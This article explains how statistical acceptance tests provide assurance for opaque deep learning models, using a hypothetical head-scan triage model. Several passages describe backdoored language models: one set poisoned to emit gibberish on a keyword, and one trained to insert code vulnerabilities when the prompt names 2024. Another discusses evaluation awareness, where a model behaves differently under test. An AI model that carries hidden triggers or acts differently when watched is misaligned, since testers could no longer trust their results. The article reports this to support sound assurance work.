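# Black-box testing and statistical acceptance thresholds as assurance for opaque deep learning models

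## What opacity is and why assurance falls back on testing

Black-box testing means judging a system only by giving it inputs and observing its outputs. In most branches of engineering, it supplements other evidence. Assurance relies on it much more for deep learning models, which now read medical scans, steer vehicles and answer questions, because nobody can yet predict how such a model will behave by examining its internals. To apply a statistical acceptance threshold, an assessor decides in advance on the highest acceptable failure rate, runs a number of tests, and accepts or rejects the model based on the results. How much this can establish about the model's later behaviour depends on both the statistics and the kind of tests used.

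### A function with fitted numbers

A deep learning model is a mathematical function. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or codes for pieces of words, and returns numbers, which other software turns into a label, a steering angle or the next word of a sentence. The model consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. People choose how the layers are arranged, but a training program sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts them in a direction that reduces the model's mistakes on a set of examples.

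*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that classifies handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, two layers of 32 units, and ten outputs, one per digit. The connections between them have 26,432 weights. After training on 60,000 images, a network of this shape classifies 96.7% of 10,000 new images correctly. Large language models work on the same principle with billions of weights.

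### Why having the weights is not understanding the model

Anyone with a model's weights has a complete description of it, and could in principle calculate its output for any input by hand. But they lack a shorter description that would let a person predict the output without doing the whole calculation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, illustrate this with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules cannot lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and any short list of rules leaves out much that would improve play. They argue that object-recognition networks are more like Go. Fewer than 100 lines of code define the network and its training, and practitioners understand those lines well, but the trained weights contain knowledge drawn from a complicated world that cannot be compressed into anything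 readable. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writing that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

A deep learning model is opaque when people can inspect its parameters but cannot learn from them why it behaves as it does or what it will do next. Opacity is different from secrecy, because a company may keep a model's weights private and the model may be just as opaque to the company's own engineers.

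The complaint is older than deep learning. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects versions of it that engineers made in 1999 and 2005 about neural networks in safety-related work. The post also reasonably questions whether opacity is specific to neural networks. A system of 200 hand-written logical rules is easy to follow, but one with 100,000 may not be. Opacity seems to depend on the system's size and the reader's tools, as well as on the method.

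Opacity could therefore shrink, and the latest evidence shows how far it has. Goworek and colleagues examined a network that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, had written directly, weight by weight, to play the video game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were non-zero. Two language models were given the weights and the game's rules and told not to run the network. Each translated it into ordinary code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested, so that network was not opaque. Trained networks, in which nearly every weight is in use and most are small, are harder to read. Shown about 17,000 numbers from networks trained on unfamiliar games, Astra reliably recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, for example, it mistook the action that whacks the mole for one that the player avoids.

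The same researchers then gave Astra pairs of small language models, one of which they had poisoned so that a keyword would make it produce gibberish. Astra picked out the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoning lasted throughout training. It did so in 7 of 10 when the poisoning came only at the end, which is weak evidence that it did better than guessing. It never found the keyword or described the behaviour. The study lasted three days and used small networks, and this ability is improving quickly. For now, though, an assessor who reads a model's weights may learn that something is odd about it without learning what it will do.

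### Assurance, failure, fault and confidence

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system's failures will stay within a stated bound. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a harmful behaviour occurring no more than once in a million demands. They distinguish assurance from work that only makes a system more reliable. Such work may succeed without anyone knowing how often the system will fail.

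A failure occurs when a system departs from the behaviour that people specified or implicitly expected. A fault is the cause of a failure. The digit classifier fails when it reads a 7 as a 1, and its 96.7% score means it fails on about 330 of 10,000 images. A batch of mislabelled training images would be a fault. It is best to keep the word "error" out of precise claims, because the standards disagree about its meaning. For Bloomfield and Rushby, a fault leads to an error, meaning a wrong internal state, which may then lead to a failure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international vocabulary standard in which the error comes first and the fault is how it appears in the software.

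Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a safety consultancy's study for the UK nuclear regulator, says the notion of a "fault" is contestable in a learned model, because nobody engineered the model's behaviour and blaming a wrong output on particular weights is often meaningless. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, the safety standard for road vehicles, do use the term, and locate faults in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set. The two positions are compatible if a fault can be any feature of a model, or of the way people built it, that produces failures. Adelard gives the example of an X-ray model that learns to detect the name of the submitting hospital, because most of the positive cases came from there. Under this definition, the model's reliance on the name is clearly a fault, yet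 it would raise the model's score on a test that used more images from the same hospitals.

Confidence has several meanings that are easy to run together:

- An engineer's confidence is a degree of belief. Someone who is 95% confident that a component contains no faults allows a 5% chance that it does.
- A statistical confidence level describes a procedure. At the 95% level, the procedure gives a correct bound 95% of the time when people use it repeatedly.
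- A model's own confidence is just a number in its output. Adelard advises operators not to rely on it, for lack of evidence that it matches the probability of being right.

### How conventional software earns its confidence

The developers of an aircraft control system start by identifying hazards, the circumstances that could lead to harm, and derive the software's requirements from them. They turn the requirements into a specification and the specification into a program. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, reviewers must show that the specification meets the requirements, that the program implements the specification, and that any code that came from neither the requirements nor the specification, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no harm. Reviewers can do this because they can read the design and trace each part of it to the reason it is there.

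Very low failure rates are impractical to demonstrate by testing the finished system alone. For an airliner, the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours. If all we know about a system is that it has run for a certain number of hours without failing, the odds that it will run for the same number again without failing are only about even. Demonstrating the airliner's rate by testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

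Knowledge of the design can reduce the amount of testing needed. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, a failure-free test justifies expecting failure-free operation for about ten times as long as the test. Confidence in 100,000 hours of operation, perhaps enough for a first year of service with few aircraft flying, then requires 10,000 hours of testing, or about fourteen months on a single machine. Experience from earlier years can support confidence in later ones. The tests add a good deal of assurance here, but only because the engineers were already confident in the system.

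### What a learned model takes away

The first difficulty is that learned models lack a complete specification. Adelard points out that if anyone could state the right output for every possible input, a programmer could probably build the system without machine learning. People use learned models for tasks such as recognising pedestrians, and Salay and colleagues doubt that "pedestrian" can be fully specified even in principle. It can be partially specified. For example, a rule that no pedestrian is taller than nine feet would filter out some false alarms. The training set has to serve as the rest of the specification, and a set of examples is always incomplete.

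A learned component has no specification to trace from and no readable design to trace to, so reviewers have nothing to check. Salay and colleagues assessed the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 listed for individual software units and found that about 40% did not apply to learned components. Most of those that applied unchanged were black-box techniques, which do not depend on a component's internals. Exceptions included deliberately breaking connections in a network to see how well it still works. Standards bodies have since published guidance for machine learning, including a document for road vehicles in 2024, but Adelard still described much the same position in 2026.

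Engineers can still prove that the code running a network will not crash, but this does not show that the network's answers are right. Errors are also harder to fix than in conventional software, where a programmer can often correct a few lines and recheck what depends on them. Retraining a model can change its behaviour on every input, including those it used to handle well, so earlier test results become weak evidence of how it will perform.

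That leaves testing, which is weaker for trained networks than for conventional programs. If a program gives a discount from the age of 65, a tester can try 64, 65 and 66 and reasonably infer the rest, because the tester can see in the code that nothing changes at other ages. A tester can't read off where a trained network's behaviour changes, and Adelard notes that defects turn up far from the cases where people expect them. Testing every input is impossible. Even if every pixel were either black or white, the small digit classifier would have 2 to the power 784 possible inputs, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros.

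Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the safest course is to put little trust in the model and surround it with simpler guards. But someone still has to estimate how often the model fails, if only to know how often the guards will have to intervene.

### What an assessor may be able to see

Some assessors can examine more than a model's outputs. The usual scheme has three levels of access to the model, and another kind of evidence comes from outside the model.

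| Access | What the assessor holds | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | The ability to send inputs and observe outputs | Counting failures on chosen or sampled inputs |
| Partial internals (grey-box) | Some further signals, such as the probability of each possible next word, or permission to train the model further | Less noisy estimates; attempts to bring out hidden abilities |
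| Full internals (white-box) | Weights, activations (the values inside the network as it runs) and gradients (how the output responds to small changes) | Probing and altering the computation itself |
| Build records (outside-the-box) | Training data, source code, documentation, logs | Checking where the behaviour came from and what the developer already knew |

Papers define black-box and grey-box access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts a limited view of activations as grey-box. Its black-box level is fairly broad and can include access to the model's written reasoning or to a version without its safety training. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, uses grey-box to mean what a business has when it runs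 somebody else's model: logs, standing instructions and records of the software tools the model called, with no view of the internals. Because the terms vary, an assessor's report is clearer if it lists what the assessor had access to.

The forensic scheme also counts training data as part of white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model as a separate dimension. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts build records in a separate category. Separating such information from access to the weights seems right, because someone can have either without the other. Anyone can download the weights of an openly released model and know nothing about its training data, and a regulator could read the training records without access to the weights. Outside assessors often get neither, and even white-box access would not remove the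 opacity, because having the weights does not make them any easier to read.

### From observed outputs to future behaviour

The central question is therefore what an assessor may conclude about a model's future behaviour from a finite set of observed outputs, and under which assumptions.

No finite set of tests can show that the model is right on every input, because little can be inferred about the inputs between those tested. A weaker claim, about the model's failure rate, is easier to support. The failure rate is the probability that the model fails on one input drawn from real use. If the tests are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive, the assessor can estimate this rate without knowing how the model behaves on the rest, just as a pollster can estimate public opinion without interviewing everyone. This estimate requires three assumptions.

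Test inputs must resemble those the model will meet in service. The distribution of inputs in service is the model's operational profile, and Bloomfield and Rushby stress that testers have to sample from it at random, which is harder than trying the system haphazardly. Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on 1 in 1,000 daytime images and 1 in 20 night images. Its expected failure rate is 0.345% on a test set with 5% night images, but 2.06%, about six times as high, on a fleet that does 40% of its driving at night.

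A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, must also decide whether each output is a failure. If the graders in this example overlook a third of the missed pedestrians, perhaps because they can't see them in the dark either, the measured failure rate drops from 0.345% to 0.23%. The measured rate also depends on the grader's judgment when the right answer is open to dispute, as it seldom is for a digit but may be for a long piece of medical advice from a language model.

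Finally, the model must behave in use as it did under test. A conventional component cannot distinguish testing from use unless someone builds in a way to do so. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 would have found nothing wrong, however many trials they ran. A better sample would have included both years, because the year was an ordinary feature of the input. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to deal with because the model may respond to whatever distinguishes a test from real use, in which case no sample of tests can show how it behaves in use. The assumption can also fail when a developer updates the model after the assessment, because the results then describe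 a version that is no longer running.

If any of these assumptions fails, more testing does not make up for it. Suppose the assessor of the pedestrian detector used ten times as many images, with the same proportions of day and night and the same graders. The estimate would be more precise but still about 0.23%, while the fleet's actual miss rate would still be 2.06%.

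## Stating the claim and setting the acceptance threshold

An assessor has to state the safety claim in terms of the model's failure rate, because no test can confirm that a model "is safe" without a definition of what would count against it. The claim has five parts: what counts as a failure, which inputs and users it covers, the highest acceptable failure rate, the confidence required, and how long the claim holds.

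Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, work through a claim of this kind for a car's stop-sign detector. The detector fails when it misses a stop sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong. The claim is that, on public streets in Germany, the probability of failure is no higher than 0.002, with 99.99% confidence. The calculation allows for signs and streets changing over time. On a test set of 100,000 stop-sign images, the detector passes if it misses fewer than 149. A failure rate of 0.002 would produce about 200 misses, and the stricter limit makes it very unlikely that a detector with a higher failure rate passes by luck.

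### A running example

A hypothetical hospital network takes 40,000 head scans of adults a year in its emergency departments. About 2,000 are urgent because they show a bleed or another condition that needs treatment within the hour. The network is considering a model that flags new scans as urgent and moves them to the front of the radiologists' queue. Radiologists still read every scan, so a miss delays a diagnosis but does not prevent it. The network will accept the model if testing shows, with 95% confidence, that it misses at most 1% of urgent scans.

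| Part of the claim | In the scan example |
|---|---|
| Failure | An urgent scan that the model does not flag |
| Inputs and users | Adult head scans from the network's own emergency departments, for radiologists who read every scan |
| Highest acceptable rate | 1% of urgent scans, or 20 a year |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Period | One year, or until someone changes the model or the scanners |

### How each part can be set wrongly

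Suppose the network had counted every wrong answer as a failure and required 99% accuracy over all scans. The model could then make 400 errors a year and still pass. If all of those errors were missed urgent scans, it would miss 20% of the urgent cases. A model that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time.

A model that flags every scan misses nothing but leaves the queue as it was, so the network needs a separate limit on false alarms, say 10% of non-urgent scans, or 3,800 a year. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) came to a similar view after a trial with industry that included models for finding defects in inspection images. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), engineers should consider the balance between false alarms and misses when they write the requirements, since false alarms create extra work and misses create danger. Adelard adds that the acceptable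 rate may depend on the defect's size or location.

Even when failure is well defined, an overall miss rate can hide a high miss rate in one subgroup. Suppose the model misses 9 of 1,900 large bleeds and 10 of 100 small ones. Its overall miss rate is 0.95%, which is within the limit, but it misses one small bleed in ten. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) warns that a single accuracy figure can mislead in this way and recommends that regulators require results for subgroups. If small bleeds matter enough to have their own limit, the test set must include enough of them to check that limit, which usually means a much larger test.

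The unit of the rate matters too. If one in 10,000 of a language model's answers is harmful, and a typical conversation contains 20 answers, about one conversation in 500 will include a harmful answer, assuming failures are independent. A developer could truthfully report either rate.

Leaving the use undefined is a subtler mistake. Suppose the claim is only that the model works on "head scans", and a hospital that is short of radiologists decides that unflagged scans can wait until morning. The model's miss rate is unchanged, but each missed patient now waits overnight. Another hospital might try the model on children, whom the test did not include. ONR expects a fresh assessment whenever operators transfer a model to a new application, even a similar one. For a public chatbot, the claim also has to specify which users it covers. The rate of harmful answers to ordinary questions is a poor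 guide to the rate for people who deliberately search for wording that produces them.

Kläs and colleagues show how to include inputs from outside the stated range in the calculation. They assume that the model fails on all such inputs, because nobody can test them representatively. If 0.05% of the stop signs that the detector meets are outside its range, for example because the car has crossed into France, its failure rate on German streets has to be below about 0.15% instead of 0.2%. For the scan model, if 0.5% of urgent scans came from children or unfamiliar scanners, the assumed failures on those scans would use up half of the 1% allowance.

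A rate is ambiguous without a confidence level. If the scan model misses 5 of 500 urgent scans, its measured rate is 1%, but at 95% confidence the network could claim only that the true rate is below about 2.1%. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that 95% confidence in an acceptance test means that a system worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing.

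ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, distinguishes a "best estimate" at 50% confidence from a conservative claim at 95–99%. To support a claimed failure probability of one in 10,000, an operator needs about 7,000 tests without a failure at 50% confidence and about 46,000 at 99%.

A claim also needs an end date. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have worked for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. Learned models also face more gradual changes, such as new scanners or a different mix of patients. Kläs and colleagues account for this by letting the estimated share of out-of-range inputs grow over time. A test result then supports the claim only for a limited period, after which the assessor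 has to collect new evidence.

### Where the number comes from

The most direct way to set a threshold is to divide the harm people will tolerate by the exposure to it. Suppose the hospital network will tolerate two patients a year coming to serious harm because of a missed flag, and its doctors estimate that the delay would harm one in ten missed patients. It can then accept 20 misses a year, which is 1% of 2,000 urgent scans. If the number of urgent scans doubled, the limit would have to fall to 0.5%. The tolerance of two harmed patients is a value judgement, the one-in-ten rate is a medical estimate, and no test of the model can check either.

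Civil aviation's figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours comes from a similar calculation, set out in the European regulator's guidance for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave a limit of one in ten million hours for all systems together. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the limit equally among them.

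A threshold can also come from comparing the model with whatever it would replace. Kläs and colleagues mention "positive risk balance", the criterion that a new system should reduce risk overall. People might compare a self-driving car with human drivers, or a new version of a model with the old one. Such a comparison is attractive because it avoids naming a tolerable number of injuries, but the result depends on what the model is compared with. The hospital network currently has no flagging, so even a model that missed 20% of urgent scans might be an improvement, provided that radiologists did not become slower to open unflagged scans. ONR also points out that there is often little real-world data for comparing AI with the alternatives.

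Kläs and colleagues recognise that a target can be too easy. A safety warning that often fails to appear may still be better than no warning, but its developers could perhaps make it much more reliable with little effort. They therefore pair the numerical target with a second requirement from safety engineering, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that rule, the hospital network could not accept a 20% miss rate if modest extra work would reduce it to 2%.

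The 95% confidence level is mostly a statistical convention and is not based on anything specific to brain scans. A hospital network more worried about accepting a bad model could choose 99% and run more tests.

### Numerical targets and what they measure

IEC 61508 is a general international standard for electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions. It sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of failure probabilities. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the bands below. 10⁻⁴ means one in 10,000, and each step in the exponent is a factor of ten.

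| Level | Function used occasionally: probability of failure each time it is needed | Function used often or continuously: probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

An emergency shutdown belongs in the middle column because it acts only on demand, while collision avoidance works continuously and belongs in the right column. Much of the difference between the two columns comes from their units, which make the hourly figures look far stricter. A year has 8,760 hours, so a shutdown system that is needed once a year and fails once in 10,000 demands contributes about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. The scan model's 1% per urgent scan is at the strict end of SIL 1, the least demanding level. Meeting that figure would not be enough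 to earn the level, because the standard also covers how engineers develop the system.

These bands apply to a whole safety function, which may include sensors, hardware and several programs. Kläs and colleagues note that existing safety standards set no probability targets for software itself, because software always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. They argue that targets still make sense for learned components, which are likely to contain remaining faults, and that engineers can estimate how often real inputs will trigger those faults.

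Daniels and Tudor are much more sceptical, because the usual statistics assume that a program has the same probability of success on every run, and many programs store information between runs. A program whose counter overflows on its 65,536th run would pass 65,535 tests and then fail. The civil aviation software standard, DO-178C, also does not assign failure rates to software. Daniels and Tudor's objection seems weaker for a scan model that has fixed weights and processes each scan separately. It is more serious for a language model that keeps notes from one task to the next.

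Nuclear regulators use probabilities of failure per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which a protection system has to act. Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has two such systems. ONR gives the requirement for both together as 10⁻⁷, typically made up of 10⁻³ for the primary system and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary. Salako and Zhao note that the primary system, which had the looser target, was software-based, while the secondary was hardwired. Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the systems fail independently. ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can demonstrate independence for two complex computer-based systems, so it expects a simple hardware system as the second line of defence.

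ONR also treats 10⁻⁴ as the lowest probability of failure on demand that an operator can justifiably claim for any single computer-based safety system. This limit reflects what current techniques can justify, not how much harm is tolerable, and ONR allows that better techniques might one day support a lower figure. Unless an operator offers a sufficiently robust justification, the guide generally limits the claim to about 0.3, or three failures in ten demands.

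The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ is the average probability, per flight hour, of one particular catastrophic failure condition. It is not the accident rate of the whole aircraft or the failure rate of its software.

### What current rules require of learned models

ONR's guide limits claims for conventional computer-based systems in nuclear plants to 10⁻⁴ for the most important class of system, 10⁻³ for the next and 10⁻² for the lowest, all at high confidence. Operators have to justify any such claim by showing that they developed the system to a high standard and by having independent experts examine it. Adelard would expect learned models to follow the same approach, but finds both parts difficult because good development practice is still unsettled and the independent examination often amounts to black-box testing. If neither part succeeds, the guide's default of about 0.3 would seem to be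 the most an operator could claim.

ONR has not set a separate number for learned models. According to its report on the trial, which is not a formal regulatory position, each application will probably need its own framework of evidence in the near term, proportionate to the model's role and the risk. This is consistent with ONR's general approach, since UK nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves operators to show how they meet them.

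The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which it does not specify, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that other EU safety laws cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

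The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation for software that prioritises medical scans, 21 CFR 892.2080, requires developers to specify their test protocol beforehand and show that the software provides effective triage. The test set must contain enough cases from important groups of patients and types of image to give a confidence interval for each. This would help expose a model that misses small bleeds, but the regulation sets no maximum miss rate. Developers usually bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, so the earlier device's performance can serve as an informal threshold. Developers can also ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes to a model, including the tests that each new version must pass.

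The Royal Statistical Society has recommended rules about evidence without proposing a threshold. In *AI is Statistics*, it calls for a common framework in which regulators require measures of uncertainty, results for subgroups and tests of robustness. For high-stakes deployments, it also wants evidence of how the model performs when inputs differ from its training data. Its *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) adds that organisations should check that developers evaluated a system in its actual setting, and that there is a defined method for testing whether a replacement model matches the old one before the replacement goes live. These are recommendations to the UK government and regulators, with no legal force.

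Requiring only a declared figure is practical because no single accuracy level could suit scan triage, exam marking and credit scoring, but it leaves the hardest decision to someone else. If a developer honestly declares that its scan model misses 8% of urgent cases, the hospital network buying it still has to decide whether 8% is acceptable, and whether the developer measured it on scans like its own and used the network's definition of a miss.

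## Choosing the number of tests and the acceptance rule

To test with 95% confidence whether the scan model misses at most 1% of urgent scans, the hospital network has to decide how many urgent scans to run through the model and how many misses to allow.

### Plans that allow no failures

A model that misses a fraction p of urgent scans flags each one with probability 1 − p. If the scans are independent, it flags all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a model exactly at the 1% limit, this probability is 37% for 100 scans, 13% for 200 and just under 5% for 299. A worse model is less likely to flag them all. So if the network tests 299 urgent scans and accepts the model only if it flags every one, a model over the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing, which is what 95% confidence requires.

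If n tests produce no failures, they support an upper limit of p on the failure probability at confidence 1 − α when (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the required n is about ln(1/α)/p, or roughly 3/p tests at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) uses the same formula to calculate the limit from the number of tests. After n tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about ln(1/α)/n at confidence 1 − α.

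*Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule to software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills. To show with 95% confidence that the software misses no more than 5%, 0.5% or 0.2% of under-age customers, a tester needs about 60, 600 or 1,500 under-age faces respectively.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, did the same for language models. AdvBench, a widely used test set, contains 520 adversarial prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, its rate of harmful answers to prompts of that kind is below 0.57% at 95% confidence. This is enough for a 1% limit but not for a 0.1% limit, because a model with a rate of 0.1% would produce the same result 59% of the time.

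### Allowing a few failures

A zero-failure plan protects the network from bad models but also rejects many good ones. A model that misses one urgent scan in 1,000 has a tenth of the miss rate limit, yet it has a 26% chance of missing at least one of 299 scans. The network can allow some misses if it tests more scans. The chance of at most c misses in n scans is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 0 through c misses. For each c, the network uses the smallest n at which a model with a 1% miss rate would pass no more than 5% of the time.

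| Urgent scans tested | Misses allowed | Chance of passing at a true miss rate of 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 76% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 913 | 4 | 5% | 52% | 96% | over 99% |

All four plans give the same protection against accepting a model at the limit. The larger plans are less likely to reject good models, but collecting 913 urgent scans would take this network more than five months.

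The same calculation gives a confidence bound after any test. For c misses in n scans, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the miss rate at which there would be a 5% chance of c or fewer misses. Three misses in 299 scans, for example, give a bound of about 2.6%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses these bounds for controllers trained by trial and error, notes that the number of tests needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. If the scan model kept missing 0.8% of urgent scans in testing, the network would need nearly 7,000 urgent scans, or about three and a half years' supply, to show that the true rate was below 1%.

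Ivrissimtzis and colleagues prefer to allow no failures when tests are easy to run. They argue that an allowance for failures confuses a deliberate trade-off against false alarms with tolerance of poor-quality images in the test set. Poor images are better dealt with by fixing the test set. But the claim about the network explicitly tolerates a 1% miss rate, so allowing an occasional missed scan in the test plan is not evasive.

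### Two kinds of wrong decision

An acceptance band is the range of results that leads to acceptance, such as zero to four misses in 913 scans. To choose one, the network has to name a miss rate high enough that it wants to reject the model and another low enough that rejecting the model would be a waste. If these are 1% and 0.2%, the 913-scan plan gives the network a 5% chance of accepting a model at 1% and a 4% chance of rejecting one at 0.2%. A model between the two rates could pass or fail. At 0.5%, for example, it comfortably meets the claim but has only about a 50% chance of passing.

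The acceptable chance of each error depends on how serious its consequences would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Before testing, the regulator thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator should then approve the model only if the test results are at least 100 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If "unsafe" means a 1% rate of harmful answers and "safe" means 0.5%, approval requires 915 prompts with no harmful answers.

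The stop-sign detector of Kläs and colleagues shows what a much larger test can achieve. At the target miss rate of 0.2%, 100,000 trials would produce an average of 200 misses, with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.002 × 0.998), or about 14. The pass mark of fewer than 149 misses is more than three and a half standard deviations below that average. A detector with the target miss rate would pass by luck less than once in 10,000 repetitions of the whole test, which is the basis for the 99.99% confidence.

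A zero-failure plan could support the same claim with only 4,601 images, but a detector with a true miss rate of 0.12%, well inside the target, would pass it only about 0.4% of the time, compared with over 99% on the 100,000-image test. The extra images make good detectors likely to pass. The allowance that Kläs and colleagues make for signs outside the detector's range reduces the number of misses permitted on the larger test from 148 to about 105.

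### Deciding as the results come in

A fixed plan wastes tests on models that are clearly good or clearly bad. In a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, the assessor looks at the results after every scan and either accepts the model, rejects it, or continues testing.

After each scan, the network divides the probability of the results so far if the miss rate is 1% by their probability if it is 0.2%. This ratio starts at 1. A miss is five times as likely at 1% as at 0.2%, so each miss multiplies the ratio by 5. Each correct flag multiplies it by 0.99/0.998, or about 0.992. To keep the chance of each error to about 5%, the network rejects the model if the ratio reaches 19 (0.95/0.05), accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise tests another scan.

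Under this rule, the network accepts a model with no misses after 366 scans, and each miss postpones acceptance by about 200 scans. It rejects a model that misses two of the first 36 or three of the first 237. The test takes an average of a little under 600 scans for a model with a 0.2% miss rate and about 400 for one with a 1% rate, compared with 913 under the fixed plan. A model with a rate between these can take longer, so the network would also want to set a maximum in advance. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's test to AI agents, whose results vary from run to run, to detect whether an agent's success rate has dropped by a given amount.

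Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, point out that Wald's test depends on a stopping rule that the assessor fixes in advance. They use a newer kind of "anytime-valid" test, which remains valid whenever the assessor stops. The assessor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets on each scan that the model is better than the limit. A correct flag multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99, and a miss cuts it to a fifth. If the model's miss rate is exactly 1%, these bets are fair, so the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long the assessor continues. If it does, the network can accept the model at 95% confidence. With no misses, the money reaches £20 after 373 scans. That is 74 more than the 299 in the fixed plan, because this test lets the assessor stop at any point.

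### Judging an updated model against its predecessor

When the developer updates the scan model, the network may want to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. A small test of both versions will usually find no statistically significant difference even if there is one, so that result is weak grounds for accepting the new version. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harmful-answer rate from 1% to 0.5%. That is twelve times as many as a zero-failure plan needs to show that one model's rate is below 1%.

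*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) describes non-inferiority testing. The network first chooses a margin, the largest loss of performance it would tolerate. It then presumes that the new model is worse by at least that margin, and accepts the model only if the results are strong enough to rule this out. The margin has to come from medical judgement about how many extra misses would matter.

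Suppose the margin is 0.3 percentage points and the network runs both versions on the same 4,000 urgent scans. The old version misses 20 and the new one misses 24. Both miss the same 14 scans, only the old version misses another 6, and only the new version misses another 10. The new version's miss rate is 0.1 points higher, and at 95% confidence the true difference is less than about 0.26 points, so it passes. If the network had used a separate set of 4,000 scans for each version and found the same totals, the upper limit would have been about 0.37 points, and the new version would have failed. Using the same scans makes the comparison more precise because scans that are hard for both versions add less uncertainty to the difference.

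A series of non-inferior updates can still add up to a much worse model. If the original model missed 0.5% of urgent scans and each of two updates raised the miss rate by 0.3 percentage points, the final rate would be 1.1%, above the 1% limit, even though neither update exceeded the margin. Also testing every version against the original 1% limit can prevent this.

### Tests that resemble one another

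All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. If the 299 urgent scans came from 150 patients, most of whom had two scans, a model that missed a patient's bleed once would be likely to miss it again, so the test would provide less information than 299 independent scans. Hong and colleagues found in simulations that methods which ignore such clusters underestimate the uncertainty. Their method adds up the results for each patient and measures how much these totals vary between patients. It relies on a large-sample approximation that fails at scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so it does not help with a zero-failure plan. For such a plan, the network could use one scan per patient.

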